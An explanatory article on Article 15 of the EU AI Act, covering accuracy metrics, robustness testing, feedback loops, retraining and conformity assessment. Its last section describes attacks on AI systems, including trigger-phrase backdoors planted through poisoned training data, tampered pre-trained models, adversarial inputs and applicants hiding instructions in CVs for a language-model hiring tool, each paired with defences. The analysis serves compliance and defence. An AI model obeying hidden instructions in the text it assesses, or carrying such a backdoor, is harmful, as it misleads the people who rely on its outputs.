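# Article 15 of the EU AI Act: accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems

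## What does Article 15 require, of whom and from when?

Article 15 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires whoever supplies a high-risk AI system to bring its accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity to an "appropriate" level and keep them there throughout the system's lifecycle. Accuracy is how well the system performs its intended task. Robustness is its ability to keep performing when errors, faults or unexpected conditions occur, and cybersecurity is its resistance to deliberate interference. The article contains no figures, so it sets no minimum score for any of the three.

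Article 15 is the last of the Act's seven articles setting product requirements for high-risk systems. The other six cover risk management, data, technical documentation, record-keeping, information for users and human oversight. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but these requirements apply only from 2 December 2027, and no authority has enforced them yet.

### Which systems, and whose duty

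An AI system can be high-risk because of its use or the product it belongs to. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, in areas such as education, employment and law enforcement. One of these uses is judging whether a person is creditworthy, so a program that scores loan applicants is high-risk. Article 6(3) exempts systems in the listed areas that pose no significant risk of harm, unless they profile people, as a credit scorer does.

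Annex I lists EU product laws. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product under one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and if the law requires an outside body to assess the product. Software that reads X-rays for signs of disease can be high-risk in this way, as a medical device. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed what counts as a safety component. Systems that serve only convenience, efficiency or user assistance, such as one that dims a lift's lights to save power, no longer count unless their failure would endanger health and safety. A system that detects a person in the lift's closing door still counts.

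Providers must ensure that their high-risk AI systems comply with Article 15. The Act, as marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a provider as a person or organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name, whether for payment or free of charge. The provider does not have to be based in the EU. A Boston software company that sells a credit scorer to a bank in Milan is a provider, and the bank, which uses the scorer under its own authority, is a deployer. If the bank had built the scorer for its own use, it would be both provider and deployer.

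Deployers have a limited role. Under Article 26 they must follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it runs and alert the provider to risks. They take on the provider's duties, including Article 15, if they put their own name on a high-risk system, substantially modify it or repurpose another system for a high-risk use. The new provider could hardly show that the system is robust without help from the original provider, which must hand over documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out converting the system to a high-risk use.

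Unlike Article 15, which applies to high-risk AI systems, Article 55 applies to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. It requires model evaluation with adversarial testing, mitigation of systemic risks, incident reporting and "adequate" cybersecurity, but does not separately require accuracy or robustness.

### The five paragraphs

The European Commission's *Article 15*, a page on its help desk for the Act, reproduces the article's text below a short summary. The summary has no legal force and is softer than the law in places. In the summary, for example, systems "should be resilient" to errors, while the law uses "shall".

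Paragraph 1 requires providers to design and develop high-risk systems so that they reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". The period this covers is unclear, because the Act does not define "lifecycle" and uses "lifetime" in Article 12. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025), a legal analysis that also draws on machine-learning research, offers two readings. The words may be synonyms, or "lifetime" may cover only the years in operation and "lifecycle" everything from first design to decommissioning. The wider reading is in tension with Article 2(8), which exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market, but it may still mean that providers have to consider the requirements during design.

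The duty also applies to the whole system, which includes sensors, databases and interfaces as well as the trained model that machine-learning research mostly studies. Nolte and colleagues conclude that a provider must assess each component individually and use the results to assess the system as a whole.

Paragraph 2 binds only the Commission, which must "encourage, as appropriate" the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, in cooperation with bodies such as metrology authorities. It sets no deadline and does not require the Commission to produce a benchmark. The paragraph covers accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics", but does not mention cybersecurity. It does not suspend the provider's own duties until benchmarks exist.

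Paragraph 3 requires the provider to declare the system's levels of accuracy, and the metrics used to measure them, in the instructions for use that the deployer receives with the system. A system with poor accuracy can meet this disclosure duty and still fail paragraph 1. Article 13 extends the disclosure to robustness and cybersecurity, and to foreseeable circumstances that could affect any of the three.

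Paragraph 4, on robustness, requires a high-risk system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, particularly where it interacts with people or other systems. The provider must take technical and organisational measures to achieve this, which may include backup or fail-safe plans. If the system continues to learn after sale, the provider must also eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs, and mitigate any that occur.

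Paragraph 5 requires systems to be resilient against unauthorised third parties who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the provider's technical solutions must address weaknesses specific to AI, such as vulnerability to tampered training data or to inputs crafted to make a model err. Nolte and colleagues distinguish this paragraph from paragraph 4 by intent, so mud on a camera lens would fall under paragraph 4, while a sticker designed to fool the camera would fall under paragraph 5.

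### How strict is "appropriate"?

Article 15 words its standard differently from paragraph to paragraph. Paragraph 1 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible". Paragraph 5 requires them only to be "resilient", with technical solutions "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". Paragraphs 1 and 4 seem to conflict, since a level can be appropriate without being the highest possible.

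Nolte and colleagues resolve the conflict by reading paragraph 1 as a general principle and paragraph 4 as its specification for robustness, so appropriate robustness means as much resilience as possible. Paragraph 5 requires resilience without adding "as possible", and from this they infer a slightly lower standard for cybersecurity. They explain the difference by arguing that faults and errors are mostly within the provider's control, while attackers choose their own methods and adapt to each new defence.

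The argument from the wording is sound, but the explanation is weaker. Paragraph 4 also covers faults in the environment and problems that arise from interaction with people, and a provider controls these little better than it controls an attacker. Oddly, Article 15 requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy and no later paragraph specifies that level, though many buyers will ask about accuracy first.

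Articles 8 and 9 limit what "as possible" requires. Under Article 8(1), the standard depends on the system's intended purpose and on the generally acknowledged state of the art. A provider presumably need not adopt a defence that exists only in one laboratory's paper, but will struggle to justify leaving out one that has become common practice. Article 9, on risk management, requires an "appropriate balance" among the measures used to meet the Act's requirements, and allows residual risk if it is acceptable. The balance matters because some researchers have found that making a model more robust lowers its accuracy on ordinary data, though others dispute that the two must conflict. Where they do conflict, a duty to maximise robustness would force providers to accept lower accuracy.

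These qualifications apply to both paragraphs 4 and 5, so the two standards may differ little in practice. Risk management under Article 9 is continuous, and Nolte and colleagues conclude that providers must reassess the appropriate level of robustness at regular intervals. On that view, a level that was adequate at launch can become inadequate even if the system has not changed. No court has ruled on these questions, and the Commission may interpret the requirements differently in the guidelines on Articles 8 to 15 that Article 96 requires it to issue.

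### How a provider shows compliance

The provider first draws up technical documentation, which must show that the system meets the requirements and give authorities enough information to check that it does. Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified form. The European Parliament and Council extended this option to small mid-caps, which are companies that have just outgrown the small and medium-sized category.

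Article 15 sets no numerical thresholds, so the documentation needs another benchmark. The Act mainly uses harmonised standards for this, which are European standards that the EU's standards bodies write at the Commission's request to give technical detail to a legal requirement. Once the EU's Official Journal cites a standard, a system that follows it has a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities presume it meets the requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. Following a cybersecurity standard therefore creates no presumption about accuracy. Standards are voluntary, but a provider that uses another method must justify why, for example, its level of robustness is appropriate. If suitable standards fail to appear, the Commission can adopt common specifications, which are its own technical rules with the same legal effect.

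The next step is the conformity assessment, the procedure for establishing that the system fulfils the requirements. For most Annex III systems the provider carries it out alone, so the credit scorer reaches the market without an outside check. Biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, are the exception. They can require a notified body, an independent assessor that a national authority has designated, although a provider that has fully applied harmonised standards may still assess its own system.

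Annex I systems follow the procedure of the product law that covers them, with the AI requirements added. A notified body that examines the X-ray software as a medical device examines it against Article 15 in the same assessment. Some product laws let manufacturers do without a notified body if they apply harmonised standards. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026; June version of the text that went to signature) confirms in a recital (part of the law's explanatory preamble) that this option remains available when the product contains high-risk AI. The manufacturer must then also have applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Until such standards or specifications cover every requirement, no manufacturer can use the option for such a product.

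After a successful assessment, the provider signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking, the sign that a product meets EU requirements. After the sale, it must collect and review experience from the system's use, correct problems and report serious incidents to the authorities. The Commission must publish guidance on the plan for this monitoring, with a template, by 2 September 2027.

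National market surveillance authorities supervise most systems. The Commission's AI Office is the sole supervisor of many systems that providers build on their own general-purpose models, and of those that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. For example, the AI Office will supervise a hiring tool that an AI laboratory builds on its own model and sells, but a national authority will supervise a similar tool that an unrelated start-up builds on the same model.

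Article 99 of the Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of a provider's obligations. For small and medium-sized companies, and since the Omnibus also for small mid-caps, the maximum is the lower of the two. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million can therefore be fined up to €3 million. The AI Office can also impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover to force a company to comply.

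### The dates, and what the Omnibus changed

The duties were originally due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 and to Annex I systems a year later. Standards were late and many national authorities were not ready, so the European Parliament and Council moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. They also changed which products Article 15 covers, though not its wording.

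The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A of Annex I to Section B, where Article 15 does not apply directly. The Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. For products that remain in Section A, such as medical devices, the Commission may limit the application of Articles 9 to 15 where the law specific to a product already gives equal or better protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify those cases, and until then a maker of diagnostic software cannot be sure that all of Article 15 will apply. Another addition, which covers only cybersecurity, links Article 15 to the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products.

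Systems already on the market before the relevant date need to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The date of the first sale applies to all later units of the same type and model. A provider that lawfully sells one copy of a credit scorer in November 2027 may therefore go on selling that model for years without meeting Article 15, as long as its design does not change significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

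A significant change ends an older system's exemption. Recital 177 of the Act equates such a change in substance with a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the initial conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. An older system may never have had such an assessment under the Act. If the provider retrains the system every few months, it is hard to tell which update would end the exemption.

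## How are accuracy and robustness measured, and what changes when a system keeps learning?

### What counts as accuracy

Article 15 of the European Union's *EU AI Act* (2024) requires an appropriate level of accuracy, but the Act does not define "accuracy". The closest term it defines is "performance", which means a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose.

A footnote in the European Commission's *Draft standardisation request to the European Standardisation Organisations* (2022) is more explicit. It describes accuracy as a system's capability to perform its task, and statistical accuracy, the share of all cases that a system gets right, as only one of several possible metrics. The draft's authority is limited because it predates the final Act and the Commission had not endorsed it. Still, the footnote fits Article 15(3), which uses the plural "accuracy metrics".

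Two other metrics are precision, the share of a system's alarms that are correct, and recall, the share of real cases that the system finds. Suppose a hospital runs X-ray software on 10,000 images, of which 100 show a disease. The software flags 80 of those 100 but also flags 495 images without the disease. The table compares the software with a program that labels every image "no disease".

| Metric | Calculation | X-ray software | Program that always answers "no" |
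|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | correct answers ÷ all images | 9,485 ÷ 10,000 = 94.85% | 9,900 ÷ 10,000 = 99% |
| Recall | diseased images flagged ÷ all diseased images | 80 ÷ 100 = 80% | 0 ÷ 100 = 0% |
| Precision | diseased images flagged ÷ all images flagged | 80 ÷ 575 = 13.9% | undefined, as it flags nothing |

A hospital that looked only at accuracy would buy the program that never detects disease. Accuracy of 94.85% means that about one image in twenty gets the wrong label, but it doesn't distinguish missed diseases from false alarms. Recall shows that 20 of the 100 sick patients go home undiagnosed unless a radiologist also reads the images marked clear. The hospital can use precision to plan staff time, since doctors must follow up 575 patients to find 80 who are ill.

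Precision also depends on how common the disease is. Suppose a specialist clinic uses the same software on 10,000 patients, of whom 2,000 are ill. If the rates of missed cases and false alarms stay the same, the software raises 1,600 correct alarms and 400 false ones. Precision rises to 80%, while accuracy falls to 92%. A deployer can therefore learn little from a declared precision without knowing what share of the test cases were positive.

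The most important metric depends on which mistake does more harm. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025), an analysis of robustness under the Act, gives two examples. A filter that selects videos suitable for children needs high precision, because rejecting some harmless videos is better than showing a harmful one. A shop that wants to catch most thieves may prioritise recall and tolerate false alerts.

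### What the provider must declare

Article 15(3) only requires the provider to declare accuracy levels and metrics. *Article 13* and *Annex 4*, which the European Commission's help desk reproduces, require more.

Article 13(3)(b) adds robustness and cybersecurity to the declaration, so the provider must state the levels of each that it tested and that the deployer can expect. The instructions for use must also describe, "when appropriate", how the system performs for the particular groups of people on whom deployers will use it.

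Performance by group can differ sharply from the overall figure. The X-ray software could reach its 80% recall by finding 72 of 80 cases in men and 8 of 20 in women, which is 90% of the men's cases but only 40% of the women's. A hospital that mostly treats women would want to know this before buying the software.

Annex IV requires the technical documentation to include the accuracy and robustness metrics, an explanation of why they suit the system, test logs, and signed and dated test reports. The documentation must also state the degree of accuracy for specific groups, and this requirement is not qualified by the words "when appropriate". Authorities and notified bodies can read the documentation, but deployers normally do not receive it. A provider may therefore have to document a weakness for the authorities but could argue that the instructions need not mention it. That argument would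 be hard to defend for the X-ray software, because Article 13 separately requires the provider to disclose foreseeable circumstances that affect accuracy.

Neither provision prescribes a metric, but Article 15(3) requires providers to declare the "relevant" ones. Statistical accuracy is nearly irrelevant for a rare disease, so a provider that declared only the 94.85% would satisfy only a very literal reading of the article.

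### Robustness of what, and to what?

Declared accuracy describes how well a system performs under test conditions, while robustness describes how much of that performance remains when conditions change. Tamponi and colleagues argue that calling a system "robust" is too vague to check until the provider decides which aspect of performance must remain stable (robustness "of what") and which changes the system must withstand (robustness "to what").

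They name three things that determine which changes, or perturbations, are relevant. The first is the use case, meaning the field, task and surroundings in which the system will work. A program that reads CT scans, for example, may have to cope with different scanner models, patient sizes and radiation doses. The second is the type of data, because images can be blurred or noisy, while text can contain typing errors and unusual wording. The third is the model itself, since some designs react more strongly than others to the same disturbance.

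Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies that used the same broad type of neural network to detect disease in medical images. Both measured how well the network separated sick from healthy cases before and after a change. The kidney cancer study subjected its network to six kinds of deliberate attack, each at three strengths. The tuberculosis study trained its network on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones. A good result in either test would be almost no help in predicting the result of the other.

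The two studies also illustrate the usual distinction between adversarial and natural robustness. Adversarial robustness is stability against inputs manipulated to mislead the model. Natural robustness is stability against changes that arise without an attacker, such as a different patient population or, in an example from Nolte and colleagues, a new X-ray machine that produces slightly different images. Only natural robustness falls under Article 15(4).

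Natural changes can fall inside or outside the conditions for which the provider built the system. A draft standard on testing neural networks from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC (2025) gives the example of speech recognition built for German as spoken in Germany. Background noise falls inside the intended domain, while an Austrian speaker falls outside it. Testing on Austrian speech does not commit the provider to supporting it, but the results are useful to deployers in Austria.

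### A robustness test, step by step

In a non-binding guide to robustness, the Spanish AI supervisor AESIA (2025) describes a test for a system that detects false complaints. AESIA treats classifying a genuine complaint as false as an especially serious error, because nobody then deals with the complaint properly. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the test.

To set a baseline, the provider collects 500 genuine and 500 false complaints. The system recognises 460 of the genuine ones, or 92%, and this percentage must remain stable.

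The next step is to choose the perturbation. In AESIA's guide, 5% of the words in each complaint are replaced at random, because a stray keyword should not determine whether someone is judged to be lying. Before running the test, the provider also sets the largest drop in performance it will accept, say three percentage points. If it set the limit afterwards, it could choose one just above the drop it had found.

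On the altered complaints the system recognises 440 of the 500 genuine ones, or 88%. The loss is four points and the system fails.

The provider should check which individual verdicts changed. A four-point fall in recall could mean that the system rejected 35 complaints it had previously recognised and accepted 15 it had previously rejected. Its verdict would then have changed in 50 of the 500 cases, or one in ten, and the result would look much worse if the provider had required stable verdicts instead of stable recall. With 500 complaints, the measured loss is also uncertain by nearly three points in either direction. The true loss could therefore be below the limit, and a larger test would be worth the effort.

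Passing a robustness test shows only that a system can handle the changes that the provider tested. ISO/IEC's draft calls for testing each perturbation separately where possible and then testing meaningful combinations, because a network that handles blur and poor light separately may fail when they occur together. AESIA adds that a result for one set of samples does not guarantee the same behaviour on others.

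The tolerated loss is the weakest point of the procedure because the Act gives no figure for it. Tamponi and colleagues say it should shrink as the risk grows, so clinical decisions would allow a smaller loss than most other uses. That is sensible, but it does not tell a provider whether a loss of three points is acceptable.

### The price of robustness

Making a model more robust sometimes lowers its accuracy on ordinary data. One reason is that models often learn faint patterns that are useful in clean data but disappear with a little noise. Training a model to ignore those patterns makes it more robust but also deprives it of useful information. The effect varies with the model's design. Tamponi and colleagues cite batch normalisation, a common training technique that improves accuracy but makes some models easier to attack.

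Whether it is worth giving up some accuracy in normal conditions for more robustness depends partly on how often difficult conditions occur. Suppose one model is right on 94% of sharp images and 80% of blurred ones, while a more robust model is right on 92% and 89%. If 10% of the images are blurred, the less robust model is more accurate overall, at 92.6% against 91.7%. If 30% are blurred, the more robust model is more accurate, at 91.1% against 89.8%. The provider therefore needs to know where the system will be used before choosing a model. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide if errors on blurred images do more harm than errors on sharp ones.

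A provider can also add protection around the model through redundancy, backups and fail-safe plans. Redundancy means having a second component, such as another sensor, that can take over from the first or check it. It helps only if the two do not fail together. Two copies of one model, for example, will make the same mistake on the same image. A backup can be as simple as an older version of the software or a manual procedure.

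A fail-safe plan brings the system to a safe state when something goes wrong. Recital 75 of the Act gives the example of a mechanism that interrupts operation when the system meets anomalies or leaves predetermined limits. The X-ray software, for instance, could pass an image from an unknown scanner to a radiologist instead of analysing it. But stopping can also be dangerous, as when an insulin pump shuts down without warning. A better plan for the pump might keep each dose within fixed limits and hand control to a simpler program. Frequent stops also create more work for staff, who must handle the cases the system doesn't process.

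### How a feedback loop locks in a mistake

The tests described so far assume that the system stays the same. If it keeps learning after sale, Article 15(4) also requires the provider to address feedback loops.

A hypothetical bank lends only to groups with an estimated repayment rate of at least 80%. (Real credit-scoring systems use many factors, but the mechanism is the same.) In two districts, Eastside and Westside, residents repay 90% of their loans. The bank has only 50 early records from Eastside, and by bad luck only 39 of those borrowers repaid, so it estimates Eastside's rate at 78%. The system therefore refuses everyone who lives there.

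A sample this poor would occur by chance only about once in a hundred times, but a system that compares hundreds of groups will come across a few. Because the error leads to refusals for everyone in Eastside, the bank gets no new repayment records that could correct it, and the estimate stays at 78% however often the system updates. If the early records had instead made Westside look too good, the bank would have kept lending there, and new repayment records would have brought the estimate down.

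One remedy is to lend to some Eastside applicants regardless of their score. If the bank picks 200 of them at random, about 180 will repay. Adding the early records brings the total to about 219 repayments out of 250, or 87.6%, which puts Eastside above the cut-off.

About 20 of the 200 will default. The bank loses money on those loans, and the borrowers are left with debts and damaged credit records. The bank also cannot know in advance that the true repayment rate is 90%. If the estimate of 78% had been right, about 44 would have defaulted. Lending by lot is also awkward to defend because it treats identical applicants differently.

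The bank has cheaper options, though each has gaps. It could offer smaller trial loans, or restrict the lottery to applicants just below the cut-off. It could buy data on how Eastside residents repaid other lenders, but this fails if those lenders refused them too. Removing the district from the model helps little if other details, such as the applicant's school, reveal it. The system could also refer cases to staff when the data are too uncertain. With 39 repayments out of 50, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 65% to 87%, so the data do not show that Eastside's repayment rate is below 80%.

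The legal duty falls on the provider, but the bank decides who gets a loan. The provider can build warnings and an option for trial lending into the system and explain both in the instructions, but only the bank can make the trial loans.

Detecting a loop may also require sensitive data. If the refused group shared an ethnic origin instead of a district, the bank would have to know its applicants' ethnicity to notice the pattern. In the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council added Article 4a, which allows deployers to process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". The bank must first establish that other data would not be enough. The article does not require deployers to make this check.

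### Does periodic retraining count as continuing to learn?

Some systems adjust themselves after every new case, but far more often engineers collect several months of data, retrain the model and release a new version. The Act does not say whether a system retrained this way "continues to learn".

The Act's preamble, which is not binding, suggests a narrow reading. The European Commission's *Recital 128* equates continuing to learn with "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which does not seem to cover a quarterly release prepared by engineers. AESIA's text, also non-binding, takes a wider view and includes systems that learn in a programmed manner, through data collection and progressive updates.

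The wider reading makes more sense for feedback loops. Eastside's residents are shut out whether the scorer updates itself overnight or an engineer retrains it every three months, because the new data lacks their repayments either way. The narrow reading would still leave them some protection, because Article 10, on data, requires providers who train a high-risk system with data to examine their data sets for bias, particularly where outputs influence later inputs.

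Systems that learn on their own need an additional test. ISO/IEC's draft calls for checking an updated network on both new and old data, because a model can adapt to this year's applicants and get worse at judging the kinds of applicants it previously handled well.

### Changes planned in advance

A one-off assessment is poorly suited to a system that keeps learning. Hogan Lovells' *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU* explains that assessors traditionally checked that a medical device gave the same result under the same conditions, which a device that keeps learning may not do.

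Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system is substantially modified (European Commission, *Article 43*). For a system that continues to learn, changes do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance, at the initial assessment, and described them in the technical documentation.

The exemption covers changes to the system "and its performance", so a note that the model will be retrained every quarter is probably not enough. Annex IV requires a detailed description of the planned changes and of the technical means that will keep the system compliant. For the credit scorer, a usable plan might limit retraining to the same types of data, block any release that lowers accuracy for any group by more than two points, and have the provider go back to the previous version when that happens. Adding applicants' social media posts as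 a data source would fall outside this plan.

Even on the narrow reading, planned periodic retraining can avoid counting as a substantial modification, because the Act's general definition of that term excludes planned changes whether or not the system continues to learn. The dispute over what counts as learning therefore matters more for feedback loops than for Article 43(4).

The line is still hard to draw in practice. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the think tank CERRE, describes a retailer that retrains its recruitment software on the latest twelve months of applications. The data are of the same kind as before, but the software's performance may shift slightly between demographic groups. In a variant of the case, the retailer only lowers the score that candidates need for the shortlist, which may change the risk even though the code and training data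 stay the same.

Schnurr also points out that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the initial assessment. A broad plan spares them later assessments, and since most providers of Annex III systems assess themselves, they have a reason to plan broadly. But they must show that the system would comply across everything the plan allows. The exemption also does not relax Article 15, so a scorer whose accuracy falls to an inappropriate level breaches the Act even if every update followed the plan.

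Assessing systems one at a time can miss the effects of a planned change. In another of Schnurr's cases, a hospital uses software that estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and a second system uses that estimate to set its alarms on the ward. The first system's provider releases a planned update that makes the estimates more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm system was tested with the old estimates, so it may perform worse with the new ones even though it has not itself been changed. Neither system has undergone a substantial modification. Schnurr asks the Commission to address such combinations in its forthcoming guidelines and to give examples of updates that do and do not require a new assessment.

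## Which attacks must a system withstand, and what counts as protection?

Article 15(5) covers attacks by "unauthorised third parties", including ordinary ones such as logging in with a stolen password. It also names five threats specific to AI: data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws.

The Act does not explain what makes a vulnerability specific to AI. Nolte and colleagues suggest imagining that the trained model is replaced with fixed rules written by people. If the vulnerability would disappear, it is specific to AI. A thief with an administrator's password could tamper with a rule-based credit scorer just as easily, so that vulnerability is not specific to AI. False repayment records in the training data are an AI-specific vulnerability because they would not affect a scorer that never learned from data.

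Nolte and colleagues read the five threats as examples, so a provider may also have to address AI-specific attacks that the Act does not name. But the paragraph requires these measures only "where appropriate". A company that trains its credit scorer from scratch has no pre-trained component that an attacker could tamper with, so it needs no defence against model poisoning.

### Data poisoning

In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with a model's training data before or during training. For example, a fraud ring could add fake repayment records to a credit scorer's training data so that the scorer learns to treat a certain employer as a sign of reliability. Members of the ring then name that employer on their loan applications. The bank loses money, and honest applicants may pay higher interest rates as a result. If the scorer is retrained every quarter, the ring has a new opportunity to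 poison the data each time.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere tested how much poisoned data an attacker needs. They trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. They also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes and ran every set-up three times, for a total of 72 models.

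A hundred documents did not work reliably, but 250 worked at every model size tested. The largest model was trained on more than twenty times as much text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Larger training sets offered no protection against this attack, because it did not require control of a fixed share of the data.

However, producing gibberish is a crude effect, and the experiment does not show that 250 documents could teach a model to do something as subtle as favour fraudulent loans. A bank's own records are also much harder for outsiders to reach than text on the web.

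Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied a more realistic harm in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*. They replaced 0.001% of the training text with medical misinformation, and the resulting models made harmful medical statements more often, without needing a trigger phrase. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard medical benchmarks, so a provider could declare a correct accuracy figure for a poisoned system.

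As a defence, Alber and colleagues checked the models' statements against a database of established medical relationships. This caught 91.9% of the harmful content, and about one alarm in five was false. The method needs a trustworthy reference to check against, which a credit scorer lacks because nobody knows in advance who will repay.

### Model poisoning

Many providers adapt models trained by others to their own task. In model poisoning, as the Act describes it, an attacker manipulates such a pre-trained component before the provider builds on it. For example, a maker of X-ray software might download a general image model that an attacker has altered to ignore tumours whenever a small mark appears in the corner of an image. The software would pass ordinary tests but miss tumours in any hospital whose scanner prints that mark.

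A provider can use a digital signature to check that the file it downloaded is the one the supplier released. The check offers no protection if an attacker poisoned the model before the supplier signed it.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example attacks a finished system through its input, leaving the training data and the model intact. In images, changing a few pixels can alter the result, and Nolte and colleagues point out that people often cannot see such changes. Someone who wants an insurance payment could alter a healthy scan so that the X-ray software reports a disease. A doctor who trusts the software may then order unnecessary treatment, and looking at the scan again will not reveal the manipulation.

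The best-known defence is adversarial training, in which the provider adds manipulated inputs, labelled with the correct answers, to the training data. It mainly helps against the kinds of manipulation the provider included, and it can reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. Defences generally do much worse against attackers who study them and adapt than against the attacks they were built to stop.

### Confidentiality attacks

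A confidentiality attack extracts information from a system, usually while it is in use and often just by querying it and studying the answers. If a clinic trained software only on patients with HIV, an attacker who found out that a person's record was in the training data would learn that person's diagnosis. Attackers can also reconstruct a working copy of a model and use it to prepare adversarial examples without the provider noticing.

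Article 15(5) lists confidentiality attacks by name, but its opening sentence concerns attempts to "alter" a system's use, outputs or performance, and someone who only steals information alters none of these. The duty must therefore be wider than the opening sentence suggests.

One defence for training data is differential privacy, which adds random noise during training so that no single record has much influence on the model. Its strength depends on a number, ε. For any possible result of training, the following must hold whether one adds or removes a person's record:

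probability with the record ≤ e^ε × probability without it

The same must hold with the two sides exchanged. With ε = 0.1, one person's record can change the probability of a result by a factor of at most 1.11, so an attacker learns very little about that person. With ε = 5, the factor can reach 148, and the formal guarantee provides almost no protection. A smaller ε requires more noise, which reduces accuracy, often most for groups with few records. Differential privacy does not stop an attacker from copying the model.

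### Model flaws

"Model flaws" differ from the other items on the list because a flaw is a weakness, not an attack. The Act does not define the term, and Nolte and colleagues found no established counterpart in machine-learning research. It could mean programming errors, but they read it as any flaw that lets someone exploit an AI-specific vulnerability, because the rest of the list concerns attacks that work even on correctly programmed models.

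This reading limits the term. If every tendency to err were a model flaw, all inaccuracy would be a cybersecurity problem, and paragraph 5 would make the rest of the article redundant. A hiring tool that gives far too much weight to one professional certificate has a flaw in the narrower sense once applicants discover this and start claiming the certificate. The flaw arises in design or training, applicants exploit it during use, and better-qualified people lose interviews. The provider can hire testers to look for such shortcuts before release, but the testers will find only some of them.

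### How prEN 18282 turns the list into steps

Article 15(5) lists threats but lets the provider choose how to protect against them. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have drafted a method in prEN 18282, which they put out for comment in May 2026. Only the contents list, introduction, scope and definitions of the draft, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), are public, but they show the order of the steps. The table applies that order to an invented hiring tool that uses a language model to rank CVs.

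| Step in the draft | Hiring tool |
|---|---|
| Circumstances | Anyone can upload a CV. The provider must protect the model, its hidden instructions and the applicants' data. |
| Vulnerabilities | The model cannot reliably distinguish text it should assess from instructions it should follow. |
| Threats | An applicant hides instructions in a CV to get a better ranking. |
| Risks | The trick costs nothing, so many applicants may try it, and honest ones lose interviews. |
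| Measures | The provider removes hidden text and looks for suspicious rankings. |
| Testing | Testers submit manipulated CVs and count how many change the ranking. |
| Documentation | The provider records the steps above and explains the remaining risk in the instructions for use. |

The draft divides most of its measures under the five verbs of Article 15(5): prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. For the hiring tool, the provider could prevent attacks by stripping out text invisible to human readers, and detect them by flagging a CV that rises sharply in the ranking although its visible content is weak. It could respond by sending that CV to a recruiter, and resolve the problem by repairing the filter and ranking the affected applicants again. In the draft, "control" means limiting the consequences of attacks over time, which is narrower than its everyday meaning. Requiring a recruiter's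 approval for every rejection would do this even if all the other measures failed.

The testing chapter has separate headings for poisoning, adversarial attacks, confidentiality and attempts to exploit the model, and one for the attacker's assumed knowledge. That assumption can decide the result, because a tool that withstands an applicant who sees only an acceptance or rejection may fail against someone with a copy of the model. The applicant sees one decision per application, while the person with the copy can try thousands of variants privately.

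The draft covers organisational as well as technical solutions, although Article 15(5) mentions only technical ones. Nolte and colleagues consider it unclear whether the Act requires organisational measures for cybersecurity. The draft leaves out conventional cybersecurity, such as protecting the servers, so a provider that followed it completely would still need another way to deal with the stolen password.

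Its definition of cybersecurity risk should also be read with care. One note, based on a general information security standard, describes harm "to an organization", whereas the AI Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A leak of patient records, for example, may harm the patients much more than the provider. The introduction does mention harm to people, and a provider should include such harm in its own risk assessment.

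### Alternative measures

The introduction to prEN 18282 allows a provider to use alternative measures where a specific technique is "not reasonably attainable", as long as it can justify them in the technical documentation. Some allowance of this kind is necessary because, for example, a small company that builds its hiring tool on another firm's language model cannot inspect the training data. But it can test the model's behaviour and restrict what the tool does with the model's answers.

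But the introduction does not require the alternative to be as effective as the technique it replaces. The provider also judges what is reasonably attainable, and for most Annex III systems nobody outside the company checks that judgement before sale. An authority can ask for the documentation later and reject a weak justification. The allowance would be safer if the final standard required providers to show by testing how well the alternative protects the system.

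### Where the draft's definitions differ from the Act

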